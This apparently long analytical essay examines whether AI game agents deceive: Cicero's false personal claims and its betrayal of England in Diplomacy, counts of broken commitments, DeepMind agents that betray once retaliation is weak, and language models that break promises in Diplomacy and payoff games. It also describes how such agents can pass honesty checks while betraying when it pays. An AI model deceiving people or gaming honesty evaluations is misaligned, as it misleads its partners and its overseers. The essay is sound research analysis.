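Cicero's claim to be on the phone with its girlfriend was certainly false, but Cicero probably did not make it in order to deceive. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the dialogue model tended to invent details about its personal life, earlier games and problems with the website. People often chat about these things during games, and the model had learned to do the same without any facts to draw on. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem, including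 "timezone" and "internet", but the message about the girlfriend got through. The filter that compares messages with Cicero's planned orders could not have caught it, because a claim about a phone call does not conflict with any order.

Park and colleagues write that they found "numerous examples" of deception but do not count them. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, so a few striking exchanges are not enough to establish how often it misled people. Park and colleagues also say that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game against England and Germany, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Deception may have helped, but Cicero also won many games through good tactics, and we can't measure the effect of deception here because we can't replay the game with an honest Cicero.

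### What the league players were not told

More importantly, the player who heard about the girlfriend did not know that Cicero was a program. The website webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some types of game include AI players. But Meta's team did not tell the people in the league which games included an AI, and the site hid usernames during play.

Brown and colleagues wanted to make a fair comparison and to see how well Cicero could pass as a person. After the experiment, they told the participants that Cicero was an AI, asked for permission to publish their conversations, and offered to talk to them directly. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* describes the webDiplomacy community as extremely receptive to the researchers, but the 82 opponents may have felt differently about finding out afterwards.

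The developers were responsible for this false belief. Cicero could not have corrected it without spoiling their test, so they cannot mean that it was honest about being an AI when they describe it as "largely honest". Brown and colleagues mention rules requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial and political settings as a possible protection against misuse of this technology. Park and colleagues want laws requiring AI systems to be clearly distinguishable from human employees.

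### Did Cicero change its mind?

Mike Lewis, one of the developers, said that the team had designed Cicero to "never intentionally backstab" but that it sometimes changed its mind. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, which they treat as errors. On its website, Meta presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics. These statements are consistent with Cicero breaking many promises, but not with it making a promise that it already planned to break.

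Park and colleagues argue that Cicero deceived England in the North Sea exchange. They say a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero made its alliance with England only after it had planned the attack with Germany.

This argument rules out a single change of mind, but Cicero could have changed its mind twice. It might have planned to attack England, switched to defending England, and then switched back. The two explanations differ in what Cicero's plan must have been when it wrote to England:

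| Message | If Cicero planned the deception | If Cicero changed its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero and Germany agree to invade the North Sea | Cicero's orders help the attack | Cicero's orders help the attack |
| Cicero promises to defend England there | Its orders still help the attack, so the promise is false | Its orders now defend England, so the promise is true for the moment |
| Cicero tells Germany to go ahead and says England thinks it has France's support | Its orders have not changed | Its orders help the attack again |

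A log of Cicero's intents could show whether it planned the deception or changed its mind. If it planned the deception, the intent behind the promise would have French units helping Germany, or at least not helping England. If it changed its mind, that intent would include an order to support England's fleet, and the order would no longer be in the intent by the last message to Germany. Park and colleagues rely on the messages and cite no intents.

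Two reversals within a few minutes would be odd for a person but are less odd for Cicero, which recalculates its plan with every message. A friendly conversation with England would also have made it slightly more likely to support England. If attacking and defending had almost the same expected value, a few messages could have changed its choice twice.

The log might also fit neither explanation. The separate machines that handled Cicero's league conversations worked "wholly independently", according to Brown and colleagues, and each also considered a set of orders that a person might discuss in its conversation. The machine writing to England could therefore have planned to defend the North Sea while the one writing to Germany planned to attack it. Both messages would then have been sincere when Cicero sent them, although Cicero as a whole was making incompatible promises.

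The intents also leave out third parties. When Cicero writes to England, its intent contains French and English orders but no German ones. The filter would compare the promise with France's planned orders, but would not detect that Cicero had just encouraged Germany to invade.

The promise to England was also conditional. A player defending against an invasion this turn has to order the support before knowing whether anyone will invade. If Cicero's current orders had nothing to do with the North Sea, the promise may have been about a later turn, for which Cicero had no considered plan to keep or break it.

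If the log did show that Cicero was planning to attack when it made the promise, the dialogue model would have written something that contradicted its instructions, and the filter for such contradictions would have missed it. Another filter sometimes discards messages that hurt Cicero's prospects, but a false promise that kept England from preparing for the attack would probably pass it. So Cicero might have kept the lie because it was useful, even though the planning system never chose to lie.

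The last message to Germany is hard to defend under any of these explanations. By then Cicero was describing England's trust as something Germany could take advantage of, and it did nothing to correct England's belief. Unless Cicero's final orders defended England, it had deceived England by the end of the exchange. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that Cicero was already planning the deception when it made the promise.

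### The 24-game study

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* measures how often Cicero broke its word, using 24 games and a rule for counting broken promises. Wongkamjan and her colleagues recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. A game usually lasted 14 turns, with ten minutes of negotiation in each turn. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

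Unlike the league players, these people knew from the start that they would be playing with a bot. The researchers asked them to guess which players were AI and to enter their planned moves before each negotiation. The researchers also asked them to label each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

The players and Cicero exchanged 27,665 messages. The researchers could not check them all by hand, so they trained a program to extract any moves that a message committed its sender to. The program then compared these moves with the sender's final orders. For example, if Germany agreed to move to Sweden but moved to Norway, the program counted a broken commitment.

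| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to other copies of Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to other people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Per message, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as people did to each other. These figures fit poorly with the description of Cicero as an expert liar, but are compatible with the episodes Park and colleagues found. If Cicero had broken commitments at the same rate in the league, it would have done so about 40 times in 5,277 messages, or once per game, which would give anyone searching the transcripts plenty of examples.

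### How reliable are the counts?

The detector makes many mistakes. Experts judged 28 messages in a sample of 4,792 to be deceptive. The detector flagged 39 messages, including 20 of those 28. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 20/39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of deceptive messages that it found, was 20/28, or 0.71.

The detector's false alarms outnumber the cases it misses, so it probably somewhat overstates deception by both Cicero and people. Multiplying each count by 28/39 to correct for this would lower Cicero's rate towards people to about 0.5% and the rate between people to about 1.1%. Cicero's rate would still be lower, but this correction assumes that the detector is equally accurate for both, and the study does not report separate error rates. If the flags on Cicero's messages were correct twice as often as those on people's messages, most of the difference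 would disappear.

Some false alarms came from conditional promises. In one game Italy said it would move if its unit in Serbia was "dislodged", meaning forced out. The program interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia and flagged Italy for not doing so. Short replies such as "Sure" also led to errors, because the program sometimes invented a move to go with them.

The detector also misses some kinds of deception. It looks only for specific moves and goes back no further than the previous message. In one game, a human playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Cicero with no intention of keeping it. The detector missed this because the agreement did not mention a move. People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, but the detector flagged only 98 broken commitments by people.

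The program would probably also have missed much of what Park and colleagues found. A story about a girlfriend contains no orders, and a general promise not to attack Russia doesn't specify a move. The promise to England was conditional, which the program handles badly. Of the four cases, it would be most likely to catch the demilitarised zone, provided that Cicero moved a unit into it soon after the agreement. The low rate for Cicero therefore covers only one kind of broken promise and leaves out some of the behaviour that people would find most dishonest.

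#### Messages and promises

A rate per message differs from a rate per promise because many messages promise nothing. The researchers annotated 8,878 messages and parts of messages from earlier human games to train their program, and about half contained no information about moves. They do not report how many commitments Cicero and the human players made in the 24 games.

Comparing broken promises per message can mislead because Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, compared with 107 for a human player. If one in five messages between people contained a promise, but only one in ten of Cicero's messages to people did, Cicero and the human players would both have broken nearly 8% of their promises. Cicero's lower rate per message would then come entirely from sending more messages.

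Cicero was less likely than the human players to break its word in any given message, but the difference is smaller by other counts. In conversations between Cicero and a human, the detector flagged 53 broken commitments by Cicero and 63 by the humans. Across all conversations, it flagged an average of 1.3 per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each human.

The totals are hard to compare fairly, because a player who makes more promises has more chances to break them. A count of promises made would resolve this. The evidence so far suggests that Cicero was no worse than the people it played with at keeping specific commitments, and perhaps somewhat better.

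### Why did people think Cicero lied more?

Players judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. In a survey, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players.

The players' judgments are poor evidence that Cicero lied more, because they were very bad at spotting lies. People marked 45 of their own messages to each other as deliberate lies. The recipients marked 162 messages as lies, but only five of these were among the 45. Picking 162 messages at random would have found about three.

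Knowing that a bot was playing may have made the players suspicious. They also got fairly good at recognising it. The study measures this with an F-score, which combines the share of bots they found with the share of their bot guesses that were right, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. People who had met Cicero in an earlier game did better.

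Cicero's messages gave players other reasons for doubt. Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, as calling what Cicero says over the course of a game "garbage". In May's view, Cicero repeats things that Diplomacy players have said before, which do not reflect what it is doing. A player who receives a message that doesn't fit the board may well call it a lie, even if Cicero has made a mistake or is only keeping the conversation going.

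May's criticism and the finding that Cicero rarely broke commitments can both be true, because a message can be disconnected from the game without promising a particular move. If Cicero talked at length about cooperating but never said what it would do, the detector would have nothing to check, and the other player would reasonably conclude that Cicero's messages were not very reliable.

Cicero's messages also seem to have influenced people less than messages from other people did. When Cicero suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person made it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. This does not show that people detected Cicero's false promises.

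The suspicion seems to have led people to lie to Cicero more often. They deliberately lied in about 5% of their messages to it and 2% of their messages to each other. The researchers think players believed that Cicero would not hold a grudge. In the league, people could not choose to lie more to the AI because nobody knew which player it was.

### People change their minds too

The human players' labels also bear on the developers' defence, because some players broke their word but, by their own account, were not lying when they gave it. In one game Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear, and France agreed. The person playing France marked the reply as true and then moved into Burgundy. In another game, England said that it was holding London, marked this as true, and then sent the London army to Edinburgh.

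People often seem to make commitments they mean and then break them. Experts checked 1,611 messages that people had sent in four of the games and identified 16 as deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of these as lies. Some of the other senders may not have wanted to admit to lying, and the experts may have made mistakes, but many of these senders had probably changed their minds. Most of the commitments that people broke may therefore not have been lies when they were made, so it would be unfair to assume that all of Cicero's broken commitments were lies.

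The researchers had no such labels for Cicero, which cannot report whether it meant a promise. Its intents could replace those labels and would be more reliable, since they show what it planned when it wrote. But Cicero sent 20,270 messages, and the researchers recorded only 2,632 intents, which they used to measure persuasion. To separate its changes of mind from its lies, they would need the intent behind each of the 53 messages in which the detector found Cicero breaking its word to a person.

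## When does keeping promises pay in Diplomacy?

Keeping promises in Diplomacy helps a player as long as the others will retaliate against a traitor and are strong enough to do serious damage. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found this by having several kinds of agent play many thousands of games against each other. The researchers wrote the rule by which each agent kept or broke its agreements, so the reason for a broken promise is known, whereas with Cicero it has to be guessed.

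### How the agents make contracts

These agents do not use language. They share two neural networks, which DeepMind trained first on human games and then by reinforcement learning. The players could not communicate during this training. One network gives a probability for each set of orders a player might submit, and the other estimates each player's chance of winning. An agent samples many possible orders, simulates what the other players might do at the same time, and picks the orders with the best average chance of winning. The networks stayed fixed during the experiments.

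A contract restricts what two players may do in the next turn. If *A*ᵢ is the set of all orders that player *i* could give, a contract between *i* and *j* is a pair (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ), where *R*ᵢ is the subset of *A*ᵢ that the contract allows. In one example, Red must move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles and may not move its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. A player who gives an order outside the allowed set has broken the contract, so players can identify a breach without interpreting messages.

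Kramár and colleagues tried two ways of reaching agreement. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is peace. Under this contract, neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help another unit to do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. An agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if that gives it a better chance of winning.

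Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes every order both players will give. Each agent can offer one contract to each other player, then chooses one from all those it has made or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so a greedy offer will probably lose to a better one from somebody else.

The agents therefore use a rule called the Nash bargaining solution, which scores each contract by multiplying the two players' expected gains compared with having no contract. Suppose each player has a 14% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises the agent's chance to 20% and the other player's to 15% scores 6 × 1 = 6, and one that raises both to 17% scores 3 × 3 = 9. The agent prefers the second contract, even though it would gain more from the first if the other player accepted.

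In their first experiment, Kramár and colleagues tested agents that could not break their contracts, called Baseline Negotiators. They played against silent agents with the same networks and won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Under Propose-Choose, two players who agree on a contract know each other's orders and can combine their units, while silent players have to guess. A Mutual Proposal contract only rules out attacks, which probably explains its smaller benefit. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more possible partners.

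### What an agent gains by breaking contracts

Kramár and colleagues next added agents that could break their contracts, as the rules of Diplomacy allow. A Simple Deviator negotiates exactly like a Baseline Negotiator, then chooses its orders as if it had made no deal. It doesn't even take its partner's promises into account.

A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract if doing so gives it even a slightly better chance of winning. To decide, it assumes that its partner will keep the contract, then compares the best orders it could give if it ignored the contract with the best orders that the contract allows.

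Both kinds of deviator beat the Baseline Negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. Baseline Negotiators are easy to exploit because they never react to a betrayal. They will make another contract with the same deviator on the next turn and again plan as if the deviator will keep it.

Neither deviator plans a betrayal when it makes a promise, so neither commits the kind of premeditated deception at issue with Cicero. When they negotiate, they value each contract as if both sides will keep it, and they decide what to do only after the deal is made. Their promises are still nearly worthless, because they ignore them when choosing their orders. A guarantee against premeditated deception therefore gives an agent's partners little protection.

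### How retaliation changes the calculation

Kramár and colleagues then built two kinds of agent that respond to betrayal. Both play like Baseline Negotiators until another player breaks a contract with them, and both hold the grudge until the end of the game. A Binary Negotiator refuses all further deals with the traitor. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the traitor lose, by choosing the orders that maximise

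*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ.

Here *V*ᵢ is the agent's chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the traitor's, and α is the weight given to lowering the traitor's chance. The experiments used α = 1, so lowering the traitor's chance counted as much as raising the agent's own.

For example, suppose Germany has a 20% chance of winning if it keeps a contract with France. Breaking it would take a French supply centre and raise Germany's chance to 25%, as long as France carries on with its war against England. France could also turn on Germany:

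| France's choice after the betrayal | France's chance | Germany's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on against England | 15% | 25% | −10 |
| Attack Germany | 12% | 13% | −1 |

A Baseline Negotiator playing France would keep fighting England, because a 15% chance is better than a 12% chance. A Sanctioning Agent would attack Germany, lowering its own chance by 3 percentage points to lower Germany's by 12. (It would do so for any α above 3/12, or 0.25.) Against a Sanctioning Agent, betrayal lowers Germany's chance from 20% to 13% instead of raising it to 25%.

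The Conditional Deviator does not foresee this. It simulates only the next turn, and its estimates of who will win come from games without contracts, so they don't account for retaliation against a player who breaks one. (Cicero has a similar limitation, since its value network does not take messages as input.) The Conditional Deviator therefore breaks contracts early in the game for small gains and is then hurt by the retaliation.

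When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Refusing to deal was a weaker defence. It greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, but they could still come out ahead when there were few Binary Negotiators.

Retaliation had already encouraged cooperation in simpler games. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), a learning agent learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but to cooperate with one that retaliated against bad behaviour.

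### An agent that chooses its moment

A smarter traitor would wait until retaliation could no longer do much harm. To test this, Kramár and colleagues built the Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until the first turn that meets two conditions:

- The immediate gain from breaking a contract is above a set threshold.
- The danger of retaliation is below another threshold.

From then on it plays as a Conditional Deviator. Its "learning" was a search over pairs of thresholds. The researchers tried each pair in more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents to find the pair that won most often.

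To measure the danger, the agent looks at the strongest player with whom it has a contract. It takes the smaller of that partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of everyone outside the contract. This number is low when the partner is too weak to hit back, or when the outsiders are so weak that the game has become a race between the two partners, who would soon fight anyway. In a pure two-player race, their chances *V*ᵢ and *V*ⱼ add up to 1, so *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ equals 2*V*ᵢ − 1, and a Sanctioning Agent would choose the same orders whether or not it was punishing the other player.

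The best thresholds produced an agent that almost always kept its word:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

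The deviator won over half the games in which it betrayed somebody, but betrayal does not fully explain that win rate. The thresholds make it more likely to betray when its partners are weak, and it was probably already doing well in many of those positions.

The overall advantage of 1.7% is tiny. If every game has one winner, the Learned Deviator won about 14.5% of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.3%. The true advantage may be close to zero, because chance alone could produce a gap this size over 40,000 games, and picking the best of many threshold pairs makes a lucky result more likely.

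Human players sometimes betray an ally late in the game too. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games of Diplomacy. In one, Austria answered a proposal from Germany with "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and immediately invaded German territory. Before a betrayal, the future traitor tended to write more positively than the victim and to talk less about future plans.

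But people are far less patient than the Learned Deviator. Niculae and colleagues report a 35% chance that a two-season alliance ends, and a 23% chance of betrayal between players who had helped each other for ten or more seasons. Kramár and colleagues suggest that people and agents both betray late because the game rewards betraying a player who can't easily respond.

### What a near-perfect record can hide

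The Learned Deviator and the Conditional Deviator both try to win and give no weight to honesty. The Learned Deviator keeps at least 99.7% of its contracts, while the Conditional Deviator breaks them whenever it sees even a small advantage. The difference comes entirely from thresholds that the researchers tuned against opponents who retaliate. An agent can therefore get a near-perfect honesty score even if it keeps its word only when breaking it would bring no benefit.

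David Hume called people like this "sensible knaves". Pigden, in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, describes them as intelligent, selfish agents who feel no aversion to villainy. Hume reluctantly conceded that injustice could be a rational strategy for them.

If an agent breaks one contract in 500, an evaluator who checks 100 contracts at random has only about an 18% chance of finding a broken one. An evaluator who watched only the first half of each game would rarely see any difference between the Learned Deviator and a Baseline Negotiator.

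Testing agents when they would gain from breaking a promise would be more informative. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) proposes varying the incentives to find out whether an AI cooperates for its own benefit or because it values the other side's welfare. But the evaluator has to vary something the agent responds to. Replacing the Sanctioning Agents with forgiving ones would not make the Learned Deviator betray them sooner, because its thresholds don't depend on whether its partners hold grudges. Giving it a weak partner and a large gain from betrayal would show at once that it breaks promises when it benefits.

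Cicero's record needs the same caution, because the 24-game study did not measure how many of its promises Cicero could have gained by breaking.

### Will agents keep punishing traitors?

Punishment also hurts the punisher. In the example, France lost 3 percentage points by punishing Germany, and it would do better if somebody else attacked Germany instead. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), an experiment with language models, calls this a second-order dilemma, since everybody benefits from enforcement but would prefer others to do it.

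The Sanctioning Agents never face this choice, because their developers programmed them to punish broken contracts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that a population of these agents is only close to an equilibrium. If the agents could keep learning, some might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. Bachrach and Kramár warn that cooperation could gradually erode, and suggest that agents may need to play each other repeatedly or keep track of reputations.

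Sanctioning Agents also always know when another player has broken a contract, but promises in ordinary language are harder to check. An agent that relied on the error-prone detector from the 24-game study would often turn on an innocent ally and fight it for the rest of the game.

Later research has reduced how much agents lose by punishing others, but has not shown that they will choose to punish. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, designed agents that punish less when punishment isn't working. In one of their games, five players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pool, which is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit and loses 0.4, so contributing is the better choice if each of the four others would fine a non-contributor more than 0.1. In practice, the agents all cooperated at fines of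 0.3 or more, even when punishers lost a lot by imposing them.

But a formula determines when these agents punish, much as in DeepMind's experiment. When Tang and colleagues made punishment an ordinary action that other learning agents could choose, most failed to use it effectively. Language models also seem slow to suggest it. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of them discussed what rules to adopt in 30 separate runs and never proposed that agents punish each other at a loss to themselves. They favored penalties imposed by an overseer or the system itself.

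Punishment by bystanders may encourage players to keep their promises. A Sanctioning Agent ignores betrayals of other players, so a traitor risks punishment only from the players it betrays. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), populations of learning agents cooperated more when third parties did the punishing than when only victims did.

Reputation has a similar effect, because a player who betrays others can lose future partners. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to judge each other and pass on their opinions, rewarding them only for their score in the game. The agents learned to cooperate, while ordinary learning agents without reputations did not.

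The good behaviour depended on whether the other players cared about reputation. Song and colleagues placed one of their agents among seven players who cared about its reputation and two who always cooperated regardless. It cooperated reliably with the seven and slightly less with the two, whom it could exploit a little without damaging its reputation too much. Reputation can also fail to sustain cooperation when the reward for exploiting others is too high. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), cooperators eventually died out as that reward increased.

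Another approach is to make promises binding, as they were for the Baseline Negotiators. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu and Ganapathi Subramanian, 2025) let learning agents commit to the plans they proposed, and these agents earned more than those trained with other methods.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to get six language models from 2024 and 2025 to cooperate when told to maximise their own points. On a scale from 0% (everybody acts selfishly) to 100% (everybody cooperates), the models averaged 7% without any help. Reputation raised this to between 23% and 32%, repeated play with the same partner to 59%, and enforceable contracts to 80%. When the models explained their choices, they mostly cited their own gain.

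Cooperation of this kind tends to weaken as the end of a game approaches. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave language models prompts that explained the benefits of cooperating over ten rounds. The models gave less and less weight to the other players' results as the last round approached. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), however, some models that made promises in repeated games broke fewer of them as the rounds went on.

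## How often do language models break their word in games?

In three studies that tracked commitments, most general-purpose language models broke between 30% and 70% of them on average. Rates in single games ranged from 0% to 99%. Some broken commitments were lies, but others were mistakes, or changes of plan that helped the other players.

DeepNash bluffs because bluffs won games in training, but nobody trained the language models in these studies on the results of the games. Their developers trained them on large amounts of text and then to be helpful and honest in general, and a written prompt gave them the rules and a goal. If such a model breaks a promise, the cause is therefore its general training or the prompt. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark built on the party game Werewolf, cites earlier findings that language models can deceive convincingly despite being trained to be honest.

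Researchers can also read what a language model writes before it acts, such as a private plan or diary entry. Unlike Cicero's intents, these texts include reasons, though they may not be the reasons that produced the action.

### Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns the Diplomacy board into text so that any language model can play the full game, including negotiation. OpenAI's o3 scored highest in the main test, in which each model played France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, but none of the models played against people.

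To measure broken promises, the researchers studied eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o searched each model's messages for promises and sorted them into four types. Another compared each promise with the orders the model gave next.

| Model | Neutrality promises broken | Defence promises broken | Joint-attack promises broken | Support promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
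| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

The average rate of broken promises per game ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how often it broke promises, although four models are too few to rule one out.

All four models broke promises to attack or give support far more often than promises to stay out of the way. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how much each promise would limit them strategically and broke the most limiting ones. But the models may have failed to carry out the harder promises. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Support for another player was especially hard to order correctly because the prompt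 listed the ways a model could support its own units but not the ways it could support another player's.

Promises of neutrality and defence are a better guide to deliberate betrayal, since a player can usually keep them by not attacking. For these promises alone, the rates of broken promises calculated from the table are about 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 26% for Mistral-Small and Qwen3, and 36% for Kimi-K2.

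The judge's instructions also defined promises broadly, including phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should...", which many players would take as proposals. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, but all three were copies of GPT-4o and could have made the same errors. These rates can't be compared directly with the 0.76% for Cicero, which was a share of all its messages rather than of its promises.

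In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and told Italy to pull back two armies, offering peace if it complied and threatening war if it refused. Italy complied. About a year and a half later in game time, Kimi-K2 sent an army from Tuscany towards Rome and wrote in its private diary that the move "disrupts Italy's southern holdings". The entry does not show whether Kimi-K2 was already planning the attack when it offered peace.

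After each negotiation, the software prompted the model to write down the moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to carry them out. Duffy and colleagues did not use these notes to calculate their rates of broken promises, so the rates combine lies, changes of mind and failed orders.

### Promises in one-shot games

Simpler games make it easier to see who gains from a broken promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six games with exact payoffs, each played once in groups of three to five.

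In three of the games, players have two options when deciding whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when the bill is shared, whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the group go, or whether to volunteer for a task that somebody must do. In the others, they have six options when deciding how many fish to catch from a shared lake, how many tokens to give to a common pool, or how much effort to put into a joint project.

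In the prompt, the researchers told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. They wrote all the announcements themselves, including the model's, and went through the possible combinations so that every model faced the same choices.

In the three-player fishing game, each player catches between 0 and 5 fish. If the total exceeds 9, the lake collapses and everybody gets nothing. Suppose the model has announced 2 fish and the others have announced 4 each. If all three keep their word, the total is 10 and the lake collapses. If the model catches 1 instead, it saves the lake and keeps its fish.

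Shi and colleagues would count that catch as a lie, because it differs from the announcement. They therefore sorted the broken announcements by who gained, assuming that the other players did as they had announced. They also calculated how often models took an opportunity of each kind when the game offered one:

| Kind of broken announcement | Effect on the model's payoff | Effect on the group | Opportunities taken |
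|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better | Better or no change | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Better | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Worse or no change | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Worse or no change | Worse or no change | 19.3% |

The models were about twice as likely to break their word when doing so harmed nobody overall. Some of the sabotage probably came from bad arithmetic, since it was common in the fishing game, where models sometimes caught enough to destroy the lake.

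Overall, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B the lowest, 29.4%.

Each possible announcement came up equally often, so a model that ignored its own announcements would still match them by chance half the time in the two-choice games and one time in six in the others. It would break an average of 66.7% of them over the six games. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7%, as if its announcements had no effect on its choices. Most of the other models gave theirs at least some weight.

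#### Did the models know they were breaking their word?

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the explanation given in each of the 20,428 cases where a model broke its announcement, and rate that model's awareness from 1 to 5. Half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. Another 16% scored 4 or 5, meaning they contained words such as "lie" or "break promise", or strategic reasoning, such as noting that others might also deviate.

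GPT-5-mini left the announcement out of 83% of its explanations, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B, the larger of the two Qwen models. Shi and colleagues conclude that when the models broke promises, they were usually pursuing the payoff without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving.

The explanations are weak evidence for this, because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning" and a model could easily leave out something it had considered. They can also be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once explained that it had announced 0 fish "to encourage others to catch more", but the researchers had written that announcement. In another published example, Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its promise to catch 0 fish, but its recorded catch was 5.

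Breaking an announcement that somebody else wrote also may not count as dishonesty. Shi and colleagues expect that models that do this would probably break their own promises too. That is plausible, but a model might equally be more consistent in keeping promises it chose itself.

### Telling a lie from a change of mind

*When Agents Lie*, by several of the same researchers, let models write their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds. The researchers ran each of 126 conditions 20 times. In 18 conditions, all five players were copies of one model, and the other 108 mixed two models.

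Every round had three recorded stages. First, each model privately wrote down what it planned to do and say. The models then made their announcements one after another, and each chose its action in private. After the round, they saw what everybody had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

The dining game shows why the private plan matters. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everybody orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 3. If one switches to the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. If everybody orders the expensive dish, each gets 2.

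Suppose a diner announces the cheap dish. There are four possible records:

| Private plan | Announcement | Order | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Changed its mind |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Premeditated deception |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned to lie but kept its word |

If a diner announces the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one, the others at the table can't tell whether it lied from the start or changed its mind. Park and colleagues likewise could see only what Cicero said and did when they accused it of planning its betrayal of England.

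The next table covers the groups made up of a single model. The first figure in each cell is the share of all decisions in which the model broke its announcement, and the second is the share in which it had planned to.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bill | 97% / 97% | 27% / 26% | 98% / 98% |
| Crowded bar | 49% / 16% | 37% / 27% | 99% / 99% |
| Fishing | 74% / 40% | 54% / 48% | 10% / 3% |
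| Volunteering | 29% / 1% | 62% / 28% | 66% / 57% |
| Common pool | 26% / 24% | 20% / 18% | 88% / 83% |
| Joint project | 15% / 12% | 0% / 0% | 25% / 19% |
| Average | 48% / 32% | 33% / 24% | 64% / 60% |

About four in five of the broken announcements were premeditated. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it almost always broke its word without planning to.

None of the models was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept its word in the joint project, where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member. Players there do best by matching each other's effort, so an honest announcement helps everybody, including the speaker. In the volunteering game, where each player wants somebody else to do the work, the same model broke its word 62% of the time.

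Some premeditated lies did no harm. In the dining game, Llama 4 Maverick broke its word as often as GPT-5.2, but it did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Its groups earned an average of 2.99, almost the maximum for a group whose members all order the same dish. GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one, and earned 2.

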